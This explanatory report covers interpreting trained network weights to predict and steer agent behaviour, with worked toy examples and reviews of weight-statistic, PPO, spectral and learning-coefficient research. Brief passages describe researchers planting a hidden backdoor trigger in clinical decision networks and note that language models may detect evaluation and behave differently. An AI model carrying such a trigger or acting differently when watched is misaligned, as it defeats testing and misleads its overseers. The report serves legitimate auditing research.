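# Interpreting trained network weights to predict and steer agent behaviour and generalisation

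## What trained weights contain and three ways to read them

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, its weights. A training procedure usually sets these numbers, adjusting them a little at a time until the program does its task well. A small game-playing agent may have a few hundred thousand weights, and a large language model may have hundreds of billions. Developers usually judge such systems by giving them inputs and looking at the outputs. Interpreting weights means using the numbers themselves to predict how an agent will act in untested conditions, to find out what it pursues and whether it plans ahead, and to change its behaviour by editing chosen weights.

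As Atkinson (2024) notes in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability*, the weights and the architecture (the plan for which numbers multiply which) together fully specify a network's behaviour on every input. They therefore determine how an agent would respond to a situation it has never met, but it is difficult to work out that response from the weights.

### A policy with eight weights

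One example is an agent in a corridor that can step left or right. At each step it observes two numbers, which give how many steps to its right a coin and a door are. A negative number means the object is to its left. The agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes, is a two-layer network.

The first layer has two hidden units, A and B. Each multiplies the two observed numbers by its own weights, adds the products, and replaces a negative result with zero. This kind of unit is called a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

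A = max(0, 0.1 × coin + 0.5 × door)

B = max(0, −0.2 × coin − 1.0 × door)

The second layer turns A and B into a score for each action.

right = 2 × A + 0 × B

left = 0 × A + 1 × B

If the coin and the door both lie two steps to the right, then A = 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.2. The sum for B is −2.4, so B = 0. "Right" scores 2.4 and "left" scores 0. The softmax, a standard formula, converts these scores to probabilities. The probability of stepping right is e^2.4 / (e^2.4 + e^0), or about 92%.

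The eight multipliers (0.1, 0.5, −0.2 and so on) are the weights, which stay fixed once training ends. The values 1.2 and 0 are activations, the internal numbers the network computes for a particular input. If the coin and the door both lie two steps to the left, the weights don't change, but the activations become A = 0 and B = 2.4, and the agent steps left with probability 92%. Real networks also add a learned constant, called the bias, to each unit's sum. Biases count as weights, and in this example they are all zero.

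### Training, generalisation and the limits of testing

Reinforcement learning finds such weights without anyone telling the agent the right action. The agent acts, the environment returns a reward (say, 1 for reaching the coin), and the algorithm shifts the weights so that actions which led to more reward than expected become more probable. Too large a shift can ruin the policy. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to reduce this risk. PPO runs the current policy for a while, estimates how much better or worse than expected each action turned out, and then makes several passes over those records to improve the policy. During these passes, it gives no further credit for raising a good action's probability once the ratio of the new probability to the old one passes a limit, typically 1.2. If the action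 had a 50% chance, for example, the credit stops increasing at 60%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82, while the version without it averaged −0.39 because training failed badly on one task.

Suppose that the coin lay at the door in every training corridor. The two observed numbers were then always equal, so only the sum of each unit's weights mattered, which was 0.6 for A and −1.2 for B. A second policy, with weights 0.6 and 0 in unit A and −1.2 and 0 in unit B, would act identically in all those corridors and collect the same reward. The two policies differ in generalisation, meaning performance in situations that training did not include. If the coin is three steps to the left and the door two steps to the right, the original policy steps right, towards the door, with probability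 80%, while the second policy steps left, towards the coin, with probability 97%. If the trainers wanted the coin, the original policy shows goal misgeneralisation, which means competently pursuing an unintended goal in new situations.

Black-box testing judges a model only by its outputs on chosen inputs. Ten thousand test corridors with the coin at the door would not distinguish these two policies. Testers would have to think of putting the coin elsewhere, though one such corridor would be enough. *AI Assurance* (2026), a guide to testing commercial AI systems, notes that test suites miss some failures because nobody thought to look for them. Testers also cannot try every input. For an agent that observes a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, the number of possible observations has more than 29,000 digits.

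Small working networks show the same fault. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2026) trained networks of 433 weights to sort radiotherapy planning requests. A request should go to a physicist if any of four rules applies, and to automated planning otherwise. In one set of training data, the rule that protects the jaw applied only when another rule did too. All four networks trained on those data missed every request in which only the jaw rule applied, but got every other family of test requests right. Nusrat and Nusrat also planted a narrower flaw by training some networks with a hidden trigger, so that they passed a certain kind of faulty request whenever the volume of the treatment target was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. Target volumes ranged from 80 to 400 cubic centimetres, and about one random request in 400 falls within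 the trigger interval.

Testing still works well when someone can specify the correct decision for every input. Nusrat and Nusrat had their four rules as code, and checking 21 networks against that code on almost 400,000 requests separated all 18 flawed networks from the three healthy ones in 0.4 seconds. Nobody has such rules for most agents, and certainly not for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a further problem with testing language models, which may recognise that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result.

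### Three readings

Summary statistics compress the weights into a few numbers, such as the average size of the weights in a layer. Computing them takes only the weight file. For each of their four rules, Nusrat and Nusrat measured the size of the first-layer weights on the inputs that only that rule uses. These weights tend to be small when a network ignores the rule, and the lowest value identified the missing rule in all 20 networks with this kind of flaw. The statistic detected none of the three networks with a hidden trigger, and the researchers had chosen it knowing which flaws they had planted. Interpreting a summary statistic generally requires a collection of other networks whose behaviour is already known. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes many weight-space methods, which treat whole sets of weights as data. Some learn from such collections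 to predict how well a network performs.

The shape of the loss or reward around the weights is a different kind of evidence. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. A researcher changes the weights slightly, runs the network again, and records how much the loss or reward changes. The solution is called flat if the loss or reward hardly changes and sharp if it changes a great deal. This method requires the weights, data or an environment to compute the loss or reward, and usually many runs.

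Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations its parts carry out. For the corridor policy, a person can do this from the file alone. Unit A becomes active when the door is to the right, and the door counts five times as much as the coin, so the agent will mostly follow the door when the two are apart. This is rarely possible in larger networks, where a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting features overlap. Researchers therefore usually run the model on chosen inputs, record activations to find where to look, and then use the weights to explain how one activation produces the next.

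Each of these readings requires having the weights, which outsiders often lack. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) assumes that the typical external regulator has access only to inputs, outputs and observable behaviour.

### Many weight files, one function

A network's weights determine its behaviour, but different weights can produce the same behaviour. The table gives three versions of the corridor policy, with their activations when the coin and the door both lie two steps to the right.

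| Version | Weights into unit 1 (coin, door) | Weights into unit 2 (coin, door) | Weights into "right" (unit 1, unit 2) | Weights into "left" (unit 1, unit 2) | Activations | Scores (right, left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.1, 0.5 | −0.2, −1.0 | 2, 0 | 0, 1 | 1.2, 0 | 2.4, 0 |
| Hidden units reordered | −0.2, −1.0 | 0.1, 0.5 | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.2 | 2.4, 0 |
| First layer × 10, second layer ÷ 10 | 1, 5 | −2, −10 | 0.2, 0 | 0, 0.1 | 12, 0 | 2.4, 0 |

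Reordering units doesn't change the network's output because each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights, and the order of a sum does not matter. Scaling doesn't change the output of a ReLU network because max(0, 10z) = 10 × max(0, z), and the second layer then divides by 10. Any biases in the first layer must also be multiplied by 10. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, proved that, under a technical smoothness condition, reordering and positive scaling are the only transformations of the whole weight space that preserve a ReLU network's function. Reordering works for any type of unit, but scaling fails for some common ones, such as tanh. The policies in the PPO experiments on simulated robots had two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, so their weights could not be rescaled in this way, but each layer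 had about 10^89 equivalent orderings.

This complicates all three readings. For example, one summary statistic, the sum of all squared weights, is 6.3 for the original corridor policy and 130.05 for the rescaled one, though the two policies produce identical probabilities. Comparing such sums across networks is safest when all the networks were trained with the same recipe, especially one that includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that pushes each unit's incoming and outgoing weights towards balance.

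Rescaling also changes how flat a solution appears. Lowering the weight from A to "right" by 0.1 reduces the probability of stepping right from 92% to 91% in the original policy, but from 92% to 77% in the rescaled one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows the general result that, in a ReLU network, rescaling can make a solution look arbitrarily sharp by a standard measure of curvature without changing the function. Measured sharpness therefore cannot explain generalisation by itself, since two networks with identical behaviour can differ in sharpness.

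The consequence is milder for mechanisms. "Unit 1 detects the door" may be true of one file and false of an equivalent one, so a finding about a numbered unit does not carry over to another training run.

Atkinson's experiments show how much reordering matters. He trained 60,000 image classifiers, each to recognise one of 1,000 classes, and then trained another network to name the class from the classifier's weights. The right class was among its ten best guesses 47% of the time. After he added reordered copies of the classifiers to the training set, up to 400 for each original, this rose to 86%. He then scrambled the order of the neurons without moving their weights to match, which destroys a classifier's function but keeps its overall weight statistics. The guesses got worse but stayed well above chance, so the weight-reading network had learned partly from these statistics, not just from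 what the classifiers computed.

### Checking a reading by intervening

A claim about what part of a network does is much stronger if changing that part has the predicted effect. Ablation means switching off part of a network to see what it contributed. Setting unit A to zero when the coin and the door are two steps to the right makes both scores 0 and lowers the probability of stepping right from 92% to 50%. When the coin and the door are on the left, the same ablation changes nothing because A is already zero. The result also depends on the replacement value. Some researchers use a unit's average activation instead of zero, and if A's average is 0.6, the probability of stepping right in the first case falls only to 77%. An ablation that has no effect is also weak evidence that a part is unused, because many behaviours run through several redundant pathways, as Barez and colleagues point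 out.

Activation steering changes behaviour by adding a chosen vector to the activations as the model runs. A common way to compute the vector is to average the activations on inputs that produce the wanted behaviour and subtract the average on inputs that do not. For stepping left in the corridor policy, this gives (0, 2.4) − (1.2, 0) = (−1.2, 2.4). Adding this vector to the activations when everything lies to the right makes the agent step left with probability 92%. The agent turns round again once the steering stops, because steering leaves the weights unchanged. Successful steering shows that the direction influences behaviour, but not how the network normally produces that behaviour, and a vector that works on one task may fail on another.

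A permanent weight edit changes the weight file. Changing unit A's weights from 0.1 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0, and unit B's from −0.2 and −1.0 to −1.2 and 0, turns the door-follower into the coin-follower. It now turns towards the coin whichever side it is on, whereas the steering vector pushes left regardless of where the coin is. A different weight edit, which lowers the bias of "right" by 2.4 and raises the bias of "left" by 2.4, gives exactly the same actions as adding the steering vector at every step.

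Edits also differ in how many of the original weights they change. In three of Nusrat and Nusrat's networks, training had shifted the threshold of one rule. A language model that read the weights repaired each network by changing one to three biases. Fine-tuning (further training on new examples) repaired the same networks but changed at least 378 of their 433 weights. For large models, engineers often store the result of fine-tuning as an adapter, a small set of added weights that leaves the original file unchanged.

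## Predicting an agent's performance on new levels from weight statistics

Computing summary statistics is the least demanding way to interpret a network's weights. Moulin, Francois-Lavet and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging weights signals*, used these statistics to predict how well game-playing agents would perform on new levels. They then added the prediction to the training objective to favour weights with a high predicted score. The predictions were good in one game and modest in the other. The new objective seemed to help in both games, though the experiment does not show why.

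### The agents and their scores

Moulin and colleagues used PPO to train two collections of agents, which supplied the training data for their predictors. In Minigrid SimpleCrossing, the agent must reach a goal in a small grid maze by finding the openings in the walls. Each Minigrid agent trained on a single level for 2 million steps and then played 1,000 test levels. The researchers used only one training level because this produced a wide range of scores, with some agents failing completely on new levels.

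CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The CoinRun collection held 3,000 agents. Each agent trained on 20 levels for 150,000 steps and then played 500 other levels.

In both games, a program generates each level from a number called a seed, and the test levels used different seeds from the training levels. But SimpleCrossing has few distinct layouts, so the researchers also added small random noise to the Minigrid agents' observations. The noise made the test inputs new, but the mazes could still repeat ones from training, so Minigrid is the weaker test of generalisation.

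The score to predict was the agent's average reward over the test levels, with a maximum of 1 in Minigrid and 10 in CoinRun. This score does not separate a failure to generalise from a failure to learn, because an agent that memorised its training levels and one that never learned to play can both score close to zero. The problem is serious for CoinRun, where training was very short. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced the game in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* and trained their PPO agents for 256 million steps, about 1,700 times as many as in this experiment.

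### Two predictors

The first predictor took the raw weights as input. Moulin and colleagues joined the weights of each policy's three layers into one array and treated it like a greyscale image. They then trained a convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, to predict the agent's score. Such a network slides small filters across an image to detect local patterns. Neighbouring rows in the weight array belong to hidden units whose order is arbitrary, so they need not be related in the way that neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually are.

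The second predictor used seven statistics from each layer: the mean, the variance, the minimum, the 25th percentile, the median, the 75th percentile and the maximum. For a layer with the weights −0.8, −0.2, 0, 0.4 and 1.1, the mean is 0.1, the variance is 0.4, and the other five statistics are the weights themselves, in that order.

mean = (−0.8 − 0.2 + 0 + 0.4 + 1.1) / 5 = 0.1

variance = (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 1.00) / 5 = 0.4

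With only five weights, the five percentiles are the weights themselves. A layer with 10,000 weights would also give just seven numbers.

Three layers give 21 statistics. The researchers kept those that correlated best with the score, 11 for Minigrid and 9 for CoinRun, and trained a fully connected network on them. They kept variances, extremes and quartiles, which mainly describe how widely the weights spread, but no means or medians. For CoinRun, they kept no first-layer statistics.

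| Game | Input to the predictor | Correlation with measured score | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | Raw weights | 0.941 | 0.89 |
| Minigrid | Layer statistics | 0.885 | 0.78 |
| CoinRun | Raw weights | 0.423 | 0.18 |
| CoinRun | Layer statistics | 0.568 | 0.32 |

The squared correlation is the share of the variance in measured scores that a straight-line fit to the predictions explains. In CoinRun, even the better predictor left about two-thirds of the variance unexplained. Moulin and colleagues regarded any correlation above 0.5 as a usable signal. They continued with the weight statistics, which passed that threshold in both games and took less computation.

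The advantage of statistics over raw weights in CoinRun is less certain. The published plots show about 100 test agents for the raw-weight predictor and 150 for the statistics predictor. With samples of that size, the 95% confidence intervals overlap, running from about 0.25 to 0.57 for raw weights and from about 0.45 to 0.67 for statistics.

An obvious alternative to any such predictor is to let the agent play a few new levels. A CoinRun agent gets the full reward if it reaches the coin and nothing otherwise. If the agents' true success rates averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, their success rates on 12 new levels each would correlate with the true rates at about 0.58, as good as the weight statistics. The real spread may differ, but few levels are probably needed.

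Moulin and colleagues present their predictor as a way to save computation. Building it for CoinRun required testing 3,000 agents on 500 levels each, which took at least 1.5 million games. Counting test games alone, the predictor saves computation only after it has assessed another 3,000 agents of the same kind.

### What the statistics pick up

The method comes from research on image classifiers. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020) trained about 120,000 small classifiers on four image datasets. Each classifier had 4,970 weights. They randomly varied the training settings, including the learning rate, the starting weights and the share of the training images used. They used half of the classifiers from each dataset to train predictors of test accuracy, and the other half to test those predictors.

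The same seven statistics, computed separately for the weights and biases of each layer, gave the best results, with an R² of 0.984 to 0.993 on the held-out classifiers. R² compares the squared error of the predictions with that of always guessing the average, so a consistent offset lowers it but would not affect a correlation. Raw weights did slightly worse, at 0.970 to 0.989. Eight numbers giving only the overall size of each layer's weights and biases still reached 0.96 to 0.98.

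Statistics of this kind depend on which values a layer contains and not on where those values are, so they cannot determine what a network computes. In the corridor policy described earlier, the weights into "right" are 2 and 0, and the weights into "left" are 0 and 1. Exchanging the two pairs makes the agent step left with probability 92% when the coin and the door both lie two steps to the right, and step right when both lie to the left. The layer still contains the numbers 2, 0, 0 and 1, so all seven statistics are unchanged. A predictor that uses only them must give the same score to an agent that walks to the door and an agent that walks away from it.

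A predictor given the raw weights can be nearly as insensitive to their arrangement as one given only weight statistics. Unterthiner and colleagues tested such a predictor by shuffling the weights within individual convolutional layers of the classifiers, which would normally ruin the classifiers. The predicted accuracy changed by less than 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The predictors work because the weights of real agents come from training and have not been shuffled. All the networks in a collection come from similar training runs, and within such a population the spread of the weights can track something that affects performance, such as how far training has progressed. Unterthiner and colleagues restricted their question from the start to weights that training can produce.

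Some of their results suggest that much of what the statistics measure is training progress. Among the classifiers trained on one dataset with two common optimisers, Adam and RMSProp, the largest bias in the final layer was below 0.1 in every network that performed near chance and above 0.1 in all the others. Every bias had started at zero, so a small maximum probably means that training made almost no progress.

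Unterthiner and colleagues also applied a predictor to 216 much larger classifiers that could overfit. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For the widest of these networks, the predicted ranking was closer to the ranking by accuracy on the training images (0.50) than to the ranking by accuracy on new images (0.32). None of the small classifiers had overfitted, and the researchers warned that their collection was therefore less likely to explain generalisation than training.

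The same doubt applies to the game-playing agents, especially in CoinRun, where 150,000 steps may have left many of them barely trained. Moulin and colleagues could check this directly by predicting each agent's score on new levels from its reward on the training levels, then seeing whether adding the weights improves the prediction, but they do not report such a check.

Predictors transfer between some populations of networks. When Unterthiner and colleagues applied a predictor from one image dataset to classifiers trained on another, tau was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 within a dataset. All the classifiers had the same architecture and range of training settings. For the agents, the useful statistics differed between the two games, which is some reason to expect poorer transfer.

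### Adding the prediction to the training objective

PPO adjusts the weights to reduce a loss. Moulin and colleagues added one term to it, where G is the predicted score of the current policy:

loss = usual PPO loss − 0.5 × G

At each update, the program computes the layer statistics, passes them to the predictor and works out how small changes in the agent's weights would alter G. The predictor stays frozen, because training could otherwise reduce the loss by making its predictions more favourable without improving the agent.

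In the five-weight example, suppose that lower variance raises the predicted score. The variance changes with each weight at a rate of 2 × (weight − mean) / 5, which is 0.4 for the weight 1.1 and −0.36 for the weight −0.8. The update therefore lowers the first and raises the second, moving both towards the mean. A percentile depends only on the one or two weights at its rank, so an update based on it changes only those weights.

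The paper's loss equation adds the new term, 0.5 × G, but its step-by-step algorithm subtracts it. Training minimises the loss, so a plus sign would favour policies with low predicted scores. G is listed as a loss under the equation, which may explain the plus sign, but elsewhere in the paper G is the predicted score. The minus sign fits the stated aim, so replications should use it.

Moulin and colleagues trained 30 agents for 1 million steps with each version of PPO in each game. Every 50,000 steps, they tested the agents on 1,000 levels not used to train the agents or the predictor. The modified version had the higher average score throughout in both games, shown as curves with standard errors. They had chosen the coefficient 0.5 because it improved generalisation most among the values they tried between 0 and 2. This biases the final comparison in favour of the modified version unless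 they used separate test levels to choose the coefficient.

#### Would a plain weight penalty do as well?

Weight decay is usually an L2 penalty, which adds a small multiple of the sum of squared weights to the loss. That sum equals the number of weights times (variance + mean²). For the five weights, it is 5 × (0.4 + 0.01) = 2.05. When the mean is close to zero, penalising the variance is almost the same as penalising the squared weights. If the predictor predicts better performance when variance is lower, much of the new term may be an L2 penalty with a learned strength for each layer.

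L2 penalties help agents generalise. Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on 500 CoinRun levels with penalties of different strengths. The penalty noticeably narrowed the gap between performance on training and test levels, and a coefficient of 0.0001 worked best. Making the agents' actions more random helped even more. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) found that L2 penalties also helped DQN agents learn features that carried over between versions of the same Atari game.

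Standard PPO without a weight penalty is therefore an easy baseline to beat. *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck* (Igl, Ciosek and colleagues, 2019) used a harder baseline for CoinRun, combining an L2-type penalty with random alterations to the images. Almost all the previously proposed techniques added to this baseline made test performance worse. We could learn more about reading weights from the 30-agent comparison if it included PPO with a tuned L2 penalty. A second useful control would be a frozen predictor trained on randomly reassigned scores, to test whether any fixed pressure on the statistics has the same effect.

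#### What happens when training optimises the predictor

Even when the predictor is frozen, training can move the agent's weights to values for which the predictor is wrong. In the five-weight example, raising the maximum weight from 1.1 to 2.1 increases the variance from 0.4 to 0.96. If that weight multiplies an input that is always zero, the agent's behaviour does not change. Gradient descent finds such changes easily because they don't affect the reward terms in the loss.

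The risk is greater in CoinRun. The predictor learned from agents trained for 150,000 steps, but the comparison ran for 1 million, so most of its predictions were for agents trained much longer than any it had learned from. The reward terms still depend on actual play, which limits the damage, and the test scores did go up. A plot of predicted against measured scores during these runs would show whether the gap between them grew.

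### Predictors designed for optimisation

Two earlier papers had trained policies to maximise a learned prediction of their reward. In *Policy Evaluation Networks*, Harb, Schaul and colleagues (2020) began with the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, where the maximum return (total reward) was 100. They generated 1,000 random policies, played each one 100 times and discarded those with an average return above 30. They trained a predictor on the rest, then took new random policies and repeatedly changed their weights in the direction that raised the predicted return.

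For policies with a single layer, this led to returns of about 70, far above anything in the training data. For policies with a hidden layer, a predictor that received the weights as one long list did not work, so Harb and colleagues replaced the list with a "fingerprint", the 40 action probabilities that the policy produces when given 20 artificial observations. These observations were learned along with the predictor. With fingerprints, the policies came close to the optimum from every starting point.

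A fingerprint solves both problems with weight statistics. Reordering the hidden units leaves it unchanged, while a harmful shuffle alters it because the policy's actions change. *Goal-Conditioned Generators of Deep Policies* (2022) notes that a fingerprint also helps because the gradient follows only weight changes that alter the policy's actions on the artificial observations. A few observations can be enough. In *General Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2022), random policies could learn optimal behaviour from the right actions in three learned states in Swimmer and five in Hopper, two simulated movement tasks.

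A fingerprint is in effect a black-box test with well-chosen inputs, because it uses the weights only to compute the gradient. It will miss any behaviour that none of the artificial observations brings out, such as one set off by a hidden trigger.

*Parameter-Based Value Functions* (Faccio, Kirsch and Schmidhuber, 2020) went back to using the weights themselves. A value function normally estimates future reward from the agent's situation. Here it also takes the policy's weights as input, so one function can estimate the return of many policies. In the simplest version, after each episode the program stores the policy's weights with the return, trains the value function on these records, and then adjusts the policy's weights to increase the predicted return. New episodes therefore keep correcting the value function's mistakes, whereas the predictor in modified PPO is frozen and is not corrected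 this way.

In Swimmer, Faccio and colleagues froze a value function after 100,000 steps of play and trained five new policies against it without further play. The new policies averaged 297, while the best policy seen in training had reached 225. These policies had no hidden layer, so each weight connected a particular observation to a particular action, and its position in the list of weights had a fixed meaning. With deeper policies, they got similar results only in the simplest environments.

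Harb and colleagues also tried learning from a fixed set of recorded play in which the best policy scored 58. New policies trained against the resulting value function reached 237, then declined to 167. One would expect such a decline when optimisation continues beyond the region where the predictor is accurate. They recommended limiting the number of steps and checking regularly that real performance is still rising. In their own procedure, they ran the policy after every step and kept the best version.

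### Spectral measures

Other summary statistics keep some information about how the weights are arranged. A layer's weights form a matrix W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW show how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns in its input. For the second layer of the corridor policy, with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 4 and 1. Shuffling the same four numbers into the rows (2, 1) and (0, 0) changes them to 5 and 0, so the eigenvalues can reveal a shuffle that leaves the mean and variance unchanged. They don't reveal every harmful shuffle, because swapping the two rows, which made the agent walk away from the door, again gives 4 and 1.

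Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney developed a theory of these eigenvalues and a free tool, WeightWatcher, that measures them without any data. The eigenvalues of a large random matrix fall within a limited range. *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019) describes how training changes this distribution in stages. A few large eigenvalues first separate from the rest, and eventually the distribution develops a long tail. WeightWatcher fits a power law to the tail, in which the density of eigenvalues of size λ is proportional to λ^−α. According to the theory, α is between 2 and 6 in a well-trained layer, while a lower value indicates overfitting and a higher one indicates too little training.

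The evidence for such measures comes from comparing published models. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) found that spectral measures averaged over a network's layers tracked the quality of image classifiers. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, including Mahoney, 2026) notes that this held for comparisons within groups of models.

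Wilson and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation. They start from the marginal likelihood, a standard measure of how well a model accounts for its data, and show that under certain assumptions they can compute it from the final layer's weights alone, apart from terms that cancel when two models share a training dataset. With the best choice of scale, the result depends on one ratio:

½ × log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues) + constant

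A lower ratio is better. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 and the geometric mean is 2, so the ratio is 1.25. The minimum is 1, which occurs when the eigenvalues are equal. Multiplying every weight in the layer by 10 multiplies both means by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged, so the measure avoids the rescaling problem that affects sums of squared weights. The ratio correlated with test accuracy among ImageNet classifiers and among two families of language models, Pythia and Qwen3.5. The derivation assumes that the final layer fits the training data exactly, so it doesn't apply to a network whose outputs someone has swapped.

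One month later, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) tested α by intervention in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They trained 100 digit classifiers with six layers, and in every layer the average α fell in the recommended range. Then they reset single layers to their values from before training. Resetting the third, fourth or fifth layer lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points, yet it often moved α far outside the range. Filling a layer with new random numbers instead reduced the classifier to guessing, but many of these networks kept an α of around 5.

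Larger models gave the same result. The researchers replaced individual layers of two ImageNet classifiers and two versions of the language model GPT-2 with random weights. The rank correlations between the new α and the model's performance were between −0.134 and 0.006. They also trained networks while keeping α within 2 to 6, 10 to 12 or 18 to 20, and found no statistically meaningful difference in accuracy. They attribute the usual range of α partly to the standard ways of choosing a network's starting weights.

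The two sets of findings are compatible. Wilson and colleagues compared ordinarily trained models and used a different measure on the final layer only. Mason-Williams and colleagues created networks that ordinary training would not produce, as in the shuffling argument. Their experiments show that a good α does not make a network perform well, but weight statistics can still correlate with performance among ordinary models. The experiments do weaken the case for using α as a training target, which researchers have tried. *Heavy-Tailed Regularization of Weight Matrices in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) proposes adding a version of α to the loss as a penalty, either early in training or at intervals.

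### Predictors that follow the connections

Newer predictors take all the weights as input, but their predictions do not depend on the order of the hidden units. Han and colleagues trace this approach to work by Navon, Zhou, Kofinas, Lim and their colleagues in 2023 and 2024. Some of these methods represent the network as a graph, with a node for each unit and an edge for each weight. The predictor combines information along the edges using operations such as addition, which give the same result in any order.

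We can see what this preserves by multiplying each hidden unit's weight from the door by its weight to "right" in the corridor policy, then adding the products.

original: 0.5 × 2 + (−1.0) × 0 = 1.0

hidden units reordered: (−1.0) × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.0

output weights exchanged: 0.5 × 0 + (−1.0) × 1 = −1.0

The harmless reordering leaves the sum unchanged, and the harmful exchange reverses its sign. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 also leaves the sum unchanged. No statistic of a single layer can distinguish the harmless changes from the harmful one, because the agent's direction depends on which incoming and outgoing weights connect to the same unit.

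Even with better inputs, a predictor still depends on how researchers scored the training collection. In CoinRun, as Cobbe and colleagues designed it, the coin always lies at the far right of the level, including in the 500 test levels. As with the coin and the door in the corridor, an agent that seeks the coin and one that runs to the right can earn the same score. Any predictor trained on those scores learns to rate the two agents equally, however it processes the weights.

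## What the shape of reward around an agent's weights says about simplicity and robustness

Researchers can measure how much reward an agent loses when its weights change slightly. Some use this to judge how complex a policy is. Others train agents so that small weight changes reduce reward only slightly, because these agents may also cope better with disturbances.

### A mouse that learns in stages

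Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in an empty room of 11 by 11 cells. The mouse moves one cell at a time and earns a reward only when it reaches the cheese. The reward is 1 if it gets there in one step and shrinks by 2% with each further step. In the main experiment, the cheese lay in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. (The caption of the paper's main figure gives about a third, but the stated setting works out at 40%.)

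The policy was a network with 15 convolutional layers. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, which is simpler than PPO and makes actions more probable in proportion to the reward that followed them. There are only 14,520 ways to place the mouse and the cheese, so the researchers could calculate the exact regret, which is the gap between the best achievable expected reward and what the agent obtains.

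The mouse typically went through three policies. The last column gives the average local learning coefficient, a measure of how complex the learned solution is, over 25 training runs.

| Policy | What the mouse does | Coefficient (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| First | Steps up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 (6) |
| Second | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it lies on the way | 126 (47) |
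| Third | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 (85) |

The first policy always reaches the corner eventually, but wastes steps bumping into walls. The second wastes no steps on the way and also collects any cheese that is not below the mouse or to its right. When the cheese is in a random cell, this happens 29% of the time, so the second policy finds the cheese in about 57% of all episodes.

Elliott and colleagues describe training as "opposing staircases". Regret stayed level for long stretches, then dropped suddenly when the mouse changed policy, and the local learning coefficient jumped at the same moments.

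### Complexity as volume

The coefficient describes how much room there is around a solution for weights that are almost as good. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with two weights, x and y. If the loss is x² + y², the best solution is x = y = 0, and the weights with a loss below a small tolerance ε fill a disc of area πε, so halving the tolerance halves the area. If the loss is x²y⁴ instead, the loss is zero whenever either weight is zero, and halving the tolerance shrinks the area by only about 16%.

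For small tolerances, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. λ is 1 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. A low λ means that many nearby weights work almost equally well, so the solution can be specified with less precision. If the loss rose quadratically in every direction, as it does for x² + y², λ would be half the number of weights. In neural networks, λ is lower because many changes to the weights don't change the output.

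### The trade-off between reward and simplicity

The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability for every possible set of weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive. The free energy of a region of weights is the negative logarithm of its share of the probability, up to a constant, so the learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. After n examples, this is approximately

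free energy ≈ nL + λ log n

Here L is the average loss at the best point in the region, so nL is the total loss on the data. The second term penalises complexity. With n examples, we can distinguish solutions whose average losses differ by about 1/n or more. The weights with loss within about 1/n of the best fill a volume proportional to (1/n)^λ, and the negative logarithm of that volume is λ log n, up to a constant.

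The first term grows in proportion to n and the second grows much more slowly, so simplicity matters most when data are scarce. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 5, while solution B has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 20.

| Examples (n) | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | A |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 | Nearly equal |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 | B |

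The preference changes from A to B when n / log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 15 / 0.01 = 1,500, so n is about 14,400. The change is abrupt because free energy is a logarithm, so a small difference in free energy means a large ratio of probabilities. If we ignore smaller terms, A is about 180,000 times as probable as B after 13,000 examples, and B is about 2.7 million times as probable as A after 16,000.

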